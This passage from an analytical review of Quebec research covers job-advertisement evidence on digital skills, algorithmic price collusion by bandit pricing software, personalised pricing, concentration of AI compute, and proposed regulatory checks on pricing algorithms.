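Aubert and colleagues also suggest that Quebec is slightly behind the rest of Canada in digital transformation, but the evidence is weak. In English-language advertisements, Quebec trails by three percentage points for any technology and six for technology beyond office tools, but many Quebec employers advertise in French. In Montreal, 35 percent of French-language advertisements mentioned technology, close to the 37 percent of English-language advertisements in Toronto. Sudbury's French-language advertisements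 were the most likely to mention advanced technology, probably because many were for the Canadian Armed Forces, which use specialised communication systems.

### What job advertisements can't show

Aubert and colleagues reason that employers would not ask for office skills so often if they could take them for granted, and conclude that many available workers must lack them. They may be right, but employers also routinely ask for a high-school diploma, which doesn't show that diplomas are scarce. A direct test of workers' skills would be better evidence, and CIRANO researchers have since planned one.

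The two thirds of advertisements that mention no technology have the opposite problem. Some of those jobs may need no digital skills, while in others the employer may assume that any applicant can use email and a spreadsheet, and a reader can't tell which from the advertisement.

Many jobs never appear on Indeed because firms promote their own staff, use headhunters or recruit at universities. Aubert and colleagues acknowledge that AI specialists may find work in these ways. Their sample also leaves out small towns and rural areas, and it covers only positions that were still open. Jobs with high turnover, such as those in shops and call centres, probably make up a larger share of the sample than of total employment.

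The study of job advertisements describes "growing" demand for specialised skills, but it covers a single month and lists the lack of a time dimension among its limitations. Without data over time, it can't support any conclusion about the effect of AI. Estimating that effect would require following similar jobs over time and comparing those that AI affected with those it did not. Job advertisements also don't show lost jobs, because employers don't advertise positions they have eliminated.

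### The training policy

Aubert and colleagues draw three goals from their findings. The first is to raise basic digital skills in every sector, including in jobs usually considered unskilled. The second is to train more specialists in growing fields such as AI and computer security. The third is to help organisations use their employees' skills better, which depends partly on how well managers understand the technology.

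The first goal usefully complements Warin's 2023 proposals, which put more weight on data science. A firm may gain little from buying a forecasting system if the staff who enter the data struggle with a spreadsheet.

The authors suggest more digital content at every level of schooling. For workers, they favour training on the job, possibly with tax credits for employers and course material that many firms could reuse. They point out that online courses, the cheapest way to reach large numbers, require some of the skills that the intended students lack. They think immigration could bring in specialists but would do little for basic skills across the workforce. They don't estimate the cost of these measures or their effect on productivity.

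### Employment since 2022

Evidence on what happened after generative AI spread has to come from other sources. In a study published in January 2026, Statistics Canada found that the number of programmers under 30 stagnated between November 2022 and December 2025. This could have happened because AI was doing work that firms used to give to junior programmers, or because technology firms slowed their hiring after the pandemic.

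It does complicate the second goal of the training policy. Aubert and colleagues wanted more people to learn advanced skills such as programming, but a shortage of programmers in 2022 would not guarantee jobs for people who finish training several years later.

Quebec's 2024 figures instead cover occupations exposed to AI, meaning those in which AI could do or assist with many of the tasks. Exposure does not predict job losses, because the same tool can replace one worker and make another more productive. In 2022, employers most often wanted office software skills for jobs in customer service and administrative support, which involve a lot of answering questions and handling documents. Generative AI can do much of this work, so the basic skills these jobs require may already have changed.

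Warin has not forecast for CIRANO how many jobs AI will destroy or create. He comes closest in the 2020 farm report, where he and his co-authors describe the digital shift as an opportunity to create many jobs in Quebec agriculture, provided that suitable training is available. They give no number, and they mean digital technology as a whole, not just AI.

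## How do Warin and his co-authors think AI changes competition between firms?

A firm that cuts its costs with AI can pass the savings on to customers or keep them as profit, and its choice depends largely on how much competition it faces. Warin has studied competition mostly with Frédéric Marty, a former board member of France's competition authority. They argue that AI could weaken competition in two ways. Pricing software may keep prices high without any agreement between sellers, and a few companies control the data and computing power that the most advanced AI needs.

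### Pricing software that learns

Firms collude when they jointly hold prices above the competitive level. Competition law usually punishes this only if the firms agreed or communicated. If each firm stops cutting prices only because it notices that rivals match its cuts, economists call it tacit collusion, which is legal in most countries.

In *Deciphering Algorithmic Collusion*, Marty and Warin (2023) consider whether a bandit algorithm makes tacit collusion easier. A bandit algorithm learns which of several options pays best by trying them, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. When used for pricing, it sets a price, records the profit and updates its estimate of how profitable that price is. It then either repeats the price that has done best so far or tries another that might do better.

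Versions differ in how they make that last choice. The simplest tries a random price a small share of the time. Another, called upper confidence bound, gives each price a score and picks the highest:

score = average profit so far + √(2 × ln *t* ÷ *n*)

Here *t* is the number of rounds played, *n* is the number of times the software has tried that price, and profits are on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term is a bonus for prices the software has rarely tried.

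Marty and Warin think bandit algorithms may reach a collusive price faster than software that learns from large historical data sets, because bandit algorithms need little past data and adapt quickly. This claim about speed is a hypothesis in the CIRANO paper, which describes the model in words and has no simulation results of its own. In a later note, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Marty and Warin (2025) say the journal version of the paper includes simulations in which independent bandit algorithms gradually settle on high prices.

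The 2023 paper is mainly about how firms signal to each other. A leading seller raises its price when sales are slow, so it loses little if nobody follows. Rivals' software can detect and match the increase almost at once, and if no rival matches it, the leader lowers its price again. Until a 1994 settlement, US airlines did something similar by posting future fare changes on a shared system. In Alberta's wholesale electricity market, where bids were anonymous, some firms put recognisable patterns in theirs so competitors could tell who was proposing a high price. Firms could still revise a bid up to two hours before it took effect.

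These cases show that price signals can work, but people devised the strategies, and it is less clear that a bandit algorithm would discover them. Marty and Warin expect bandit algorithms to read rivals' signals, yet they also explain that these algorithms, unlike the more complex Q-learning, ignore the state of the market when they choose. A basic bandit algorithm uses only data on its own profits. To respond to a rival's price, it would need that price as an extra input.

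### An example with two sellers

High prices can also emerge without signals. In this invented example, two sellers each choose a high or a low price every day. The table shows one seller's daily profit.

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller prices high | 10 | 2 |
| Seller prices low | 14 | 6 |

Whatever the rival does, the low price earns 4 more, so competition should lead both sellers to price low and earn 6. Now suppose that each uses a bandit algorithm that sees only its own profit:

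- **They always try the same price together.** The high price averages 10 and the low price 6, so both learn to price high.
- **They experiment independently, with each price equally likely.** The high price averages 6, halfway between 10 and 2. The low price averages 10, halfway between 14 and 6, so both learn to price low.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) identified this mechanism in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supracompetitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*. They showed that algorithms that ignore competitors' prices can end up running correlated price experiments, which can raise prices as high as a monopolist would set them. This happens when the experiments are informative, meaning that random swings in demand don't drown out the effect of the price. Otherwise, prices stay at the competitive level.

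Marty and Warin cite that study. The example fits their claim that trial and error can lead algorithms to prices that are profitable when competitors mirror them, but it leaves out the signals in their argument. With the same numbers, a leader that raises its price alone earns 2 instead of 6 until the rival follows. The rival has to give up a profit of 14 to follow, which makes sense only if it expects the leader to lower its price again otherwise. A basic bandit algorithm can't plan ahead like that.

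### Does this happen in real markets?

The main objection is that collusion in simulations may depend on conditions that real markets rarely meet. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports experiments in which most bandit algorithms reached competitive prices. Prices stayed high only when all sellers used the same version of certain algorithms, such as upper confidence bound, and this effect disappeared as the number of sellers grew. The paper concludes that the risk of collusion is "often overstated".

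The upper-confidence-bound formula in the two-seller example has no random element, so two copies that start together and earn the same profits will keep trying the same prices as each other. Real competitors usually differ in their costs, software and starting dates, but the example becomes more realistic if most sellers in a small market buy the same software from one supplier.

Other researchers question whether high prices in simulations are collusion. In a 2020 experiment, Calvano and three colleagues found that Q-learning algorithms kept prices high and punished any price cut with a brief price war. In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reported that such algorithms sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov investigated in *Collusion by mistake* (2024) whether the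 cause is sophisticated strategy or flaws in how the algorithms learn. Marty and Warin use that work to argue that algorithms may settle too early on a price that has worked and stop looking for a better one. Customers overpay either way, but the cause matters because better software might fix a learning flaw but could make a punishment strategy more effective.

Marty and Warin have no known direct reply to the study that calls the risk overstated. Their general answer, in the 2025 note, is that the danger is no longer just theoretical. They cite four pieces of evidence:

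- In Germany, Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by around 5 percent at fuel stations using AI pricing, and that local prices stabilised at higher levels as more stations adopted it.
- Brown and MacKay found that US online retailers with pricing algorithms tended to charge more than those without, other things being equal.
- US tenants and government investigators alleged that landlords who shared the RealPage rent-setting software raised rents by 5 percent or more above market rates.
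- In Lithuania, the operator of the Eturas booking system capped the discounts of dozens of travel agencies at 3 percent.

The German study is the most relevant, because it follows prices in real local markets as the software spreads. The American retail comparison does not show that the retailers coordinated. The RealPage and Eturas cases each involve a shared service that could align its clients' prices, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke arrangement. They are good evidence of that danger but little evidence on whether independent algorithms learn to collude.

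In 2023, Marty and Warin drew the same distinction. They called it "premature" to rewrite competition law for self-learning algorithms but thought shared pricing services might need prompt legislation. By 2025 they went further and suggested that governments might ban algorithmic strategies with a significant probability of producing parallel prices.

### Gains and harms to consumers

Marty and Warin wrote the 2025 note for a consultation by Canada's Competition Bureau. It covers much more than collusion. They are fairly positive about dynamic pricing, where the price changes for everyone with supply and demand. Higher fares at busy times encourage people to travel at other times and give suppliers a reason to add capacity. Pricing software can also reduce unsold stock and help new firms find customers.

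They are more ambivalent about personalised pricing, in which software estimates what each customer will pay. In another invented example, three customers value a product at $10, $8 and $6, and each unit costs $4 to make. A monopolist that sets a single price does best at $8, selling two units for a profit of $8. The first customer gains $2, and the third buys nothing. If the monopolist can charge each customer the most they will pay, it sells three units for a profit of $12. The total gain to customers and seller rises from $10 to $12, but customers get none of it.

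Competition can reverse this. A new firm can use personalized discounts to win customers from an established one, which may then have to respond. Where competition is weak, Marty and Warin expect a "loyalty penalty", in which firms make their best offers to customers who might leave and charge higher prices to those who won't.

Marty and Warin also describe how a dominant firm could drive out a newcomer cheaply. A grocery delivery company might offer below-cost prices only to customers who have tried a new rival in one city, and cover the losses by charging full prices everywhere else. Its average price would stay above its costs, so an authority looking at company-wide figures could miss the strategy. Marty and Warin therefore want authorities to examine prices by customer group and location.

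They are most critical of manipulative pricing, such as fake countdown timers or fees that appear only at checkout. Consumer protection law already covers much of this. They do not estimate in the note whether the gains from algorithmic pricing exceed the harms.

### Control of data and compute

The argument about market power began with digital platforms. In *Innovation in Digital Ecosystems*, Marty and Warin (2020) observed that small firms benefit from joining a large platform, but that its owner may be tempted to capture their innovations. In *Keystone Players and Complementors* (2020), they used a theoretical model to show that a central platform helps an industry innovate, but can slow innovation later if it has too much power. They also found in the model that an industry innovates more with several such platforms than with one.

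Marty and Warin (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI models in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*. Training an advanced model takes enormous amounts of data and compute (chips and data centres), but running copies of it afterwards is comparatively cheap. High fixed costs and low running costs favour large firms. Success then reinforces itself, because a better model attracts more users, whose activity supplies data for improving the next one.

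Warin and his co-authors cite studies that put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million in 2020 and GPT-4 at between $40 million and $100 million in 2023. One projection they cite puts the largest training runs above $1 billion by 2027. A handful of companies hold 70 to 80 percent of the global cloud market, so a start-up often has to rent its compute from a competitor.

Countries face a similar divide. Marty and Warin rely on a 2025 survey by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, which found AI-capable data centres in only 33 countries, 24 of which could train a full-scale model. Of the 132 major clusters, 26 were in the United States and 22 in China. Countries without AI-capable data centres may have to pay foreign suppliers and accept values built into foreign models, and they could lose access in a political dispute. A companion paper, *Data and Computing Power* (2025), is about firms' dependence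 on critical infrastructure.

Marty and Warin accept that clever engineering can lower the barrier to entry, as when DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported training a strong model for about $6 million. But they argue that large firms quickly copy such techniques and still have more compute to use them with. (They mistakenly call DeepSeek "fictitious but plausible".) Abbott and Marar, whom they cite, are more optimistic. They expect open data, synthetic data and smaller specialised models to let newcomers compete, and they warn that heavy regulation would protect the incumbents, who can most easily afford to comply.

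The evidence supports the claim that few organisations can train the most advanced models. The evidence on what this costs everyone else is weaker. Suppliers with market power could take part of the productivity gains from AI by charging higher fees, but the paper doesn't measure whether customers overpay or by how much.

### What this implies for Canada

The paper mentions Canada only briefly, as a country that has an active research community and some AI clusters but lags in training frontier models. Its general policy options still apply to Canada, which could build its own infrastructure, share facilities with other countries, use open models, require foreign suppliers to provide local facilities, or accept dependence and spread the risk over several suppliers.

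Canada has started on the first. Research Money's *Why sovereign AI must mean more than infrastructure* describes a $2-billion federal compute strategy and plans for a "Canadian Sovereign Cloud". According to BCG's *Data Centres Are the New Critical Infrastructure*, Canada has 0.3 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity and will need roughly 1.3 gigawatts by 2030 to serve its own users. Developers already plan 3.5 to 4 gigawatts, and building even half of that would give Canada enough total capacity.

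Hawkins and colleagues distinguish between a country having data centres on its territory, owning them, and getting their chips from a supply chain free of foreign control. A Quebec data centre that belongs to an American cloud company meets only the first condition. This complicates Warin's 2023 call for more data centres, in which he did not specify who should own them.

Matching the largest companies' spending looks unrealistic for Canada. Marty and Warin cite reports that Microsoft and OpenAI planned to spend $100 billion on AI supercomputing over several years, fifty times the federal strategy's budget even before converting Canadian dollars. Adapting an open model is much cheaper, and they note that a single chip is sometimes enough to do it. Most Canadian firms use AI without training frontier models, so having a choice of suppliers probably matters more to them than having a national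 champion.

### Checking algorithms before they do harm

Penalties often come too late to restore competition. De Marcellis-Warin, Marty, Eva Thelisson and Warin illustrate this with Zoom in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulations* (2020). The US Federal Trade Commission accused the company of exaggerating its encryption, but by the time the two settled in November 2020, Zoom had grown from 10 million daily users to 300 million.

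The four authors propose a transparency index that would score technology companies to help investors, customers and regulators spot risks early. They adapt it from an index by the AI Transparency Institute, Thelisson's own organisation. They also propose that regulators use algorithms to search markets for abnormal patterns. The Zoom case supports the argument for earlier checks in general, but it concerns misleading advertising, not AI. A company that misleads customers about its security might also mislead whoever compiles the index.

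In their 2025 pricing note, Marty and Warin suggest that regulators run pricing algorithms in simulated markets and see how they respond. Reading the code may not reveal collusion, because software can learn to collude without a programmer's instruction. The results would depend heavily on the choice of simulated rivals, since an algorithm that prices competitively against different software might price high against a copy of itself.

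Warin and his co-authors would add certification and regular audits, and would require firms to keep detailed price records, as financial firms do. In suspicious cases, firms might have to show that their algorithms work independently. Confidential access for regulators seems safer than full public disclosure, because competitors could use published code to coordinate.

Such checks cost money, and not every algorithm needs all of them. In *Réglementer l'intelligence artificielle sur la base des risques* (*Revue économique*, 2025), de Marcellis-Warin, Marty and Warin propose matching the obligations to the risk of each application. The pricing note applies the same idea, with the European Union's AI Act as a model. Governments could ban practices likely to cause irreversible harm and require records and disclosure where harm is hard to assess afterwards. Pricing software is difficult to classify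 this way because the same product could be harmless in one market and risky in another, depending on how many competitors there are and what software they use.

Company reporting is another possible check. *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance* (2025), by Warin, Hubert, de Marcellis-Warin and Saba, connects AI governance with the standards for corporate sustainability reports. According to the pricing note, this might help because if firms report to investors on how they supervise their algorithms, investors can put pressure on those that do it badly. That works only if the reports are specific enough to compare and someone verifies them.

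### How scholars and authorities have responded

Academic journals have published several of these papers. The 2020 paper on early checks appeared in French in *Revue internationale de droit économique* as *Intelligence artificielle et manipulations des comportements de marché*. But few economists have taken up the work. IDEAS/RePEc lists two papers that cite the CIRANO version by de Marcellis-Warin and colleagues, both by Marty, one of them with Warin.

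The Competition Bureau is the authority most likely to have used the research, since Marty and Warin addressed their 2025 note to its consultation. It is unclear whether the note influenced the Bureau. The Bureau had already identified collusion, discrimination and manipulation as possible harms in its discussion paper that June, so its later attention to them would not be evidence of the note's influence. The evidence would be clearer if the Bureau adopted one of the note's more specific proposals, such as testing pricing software in simulated markets.
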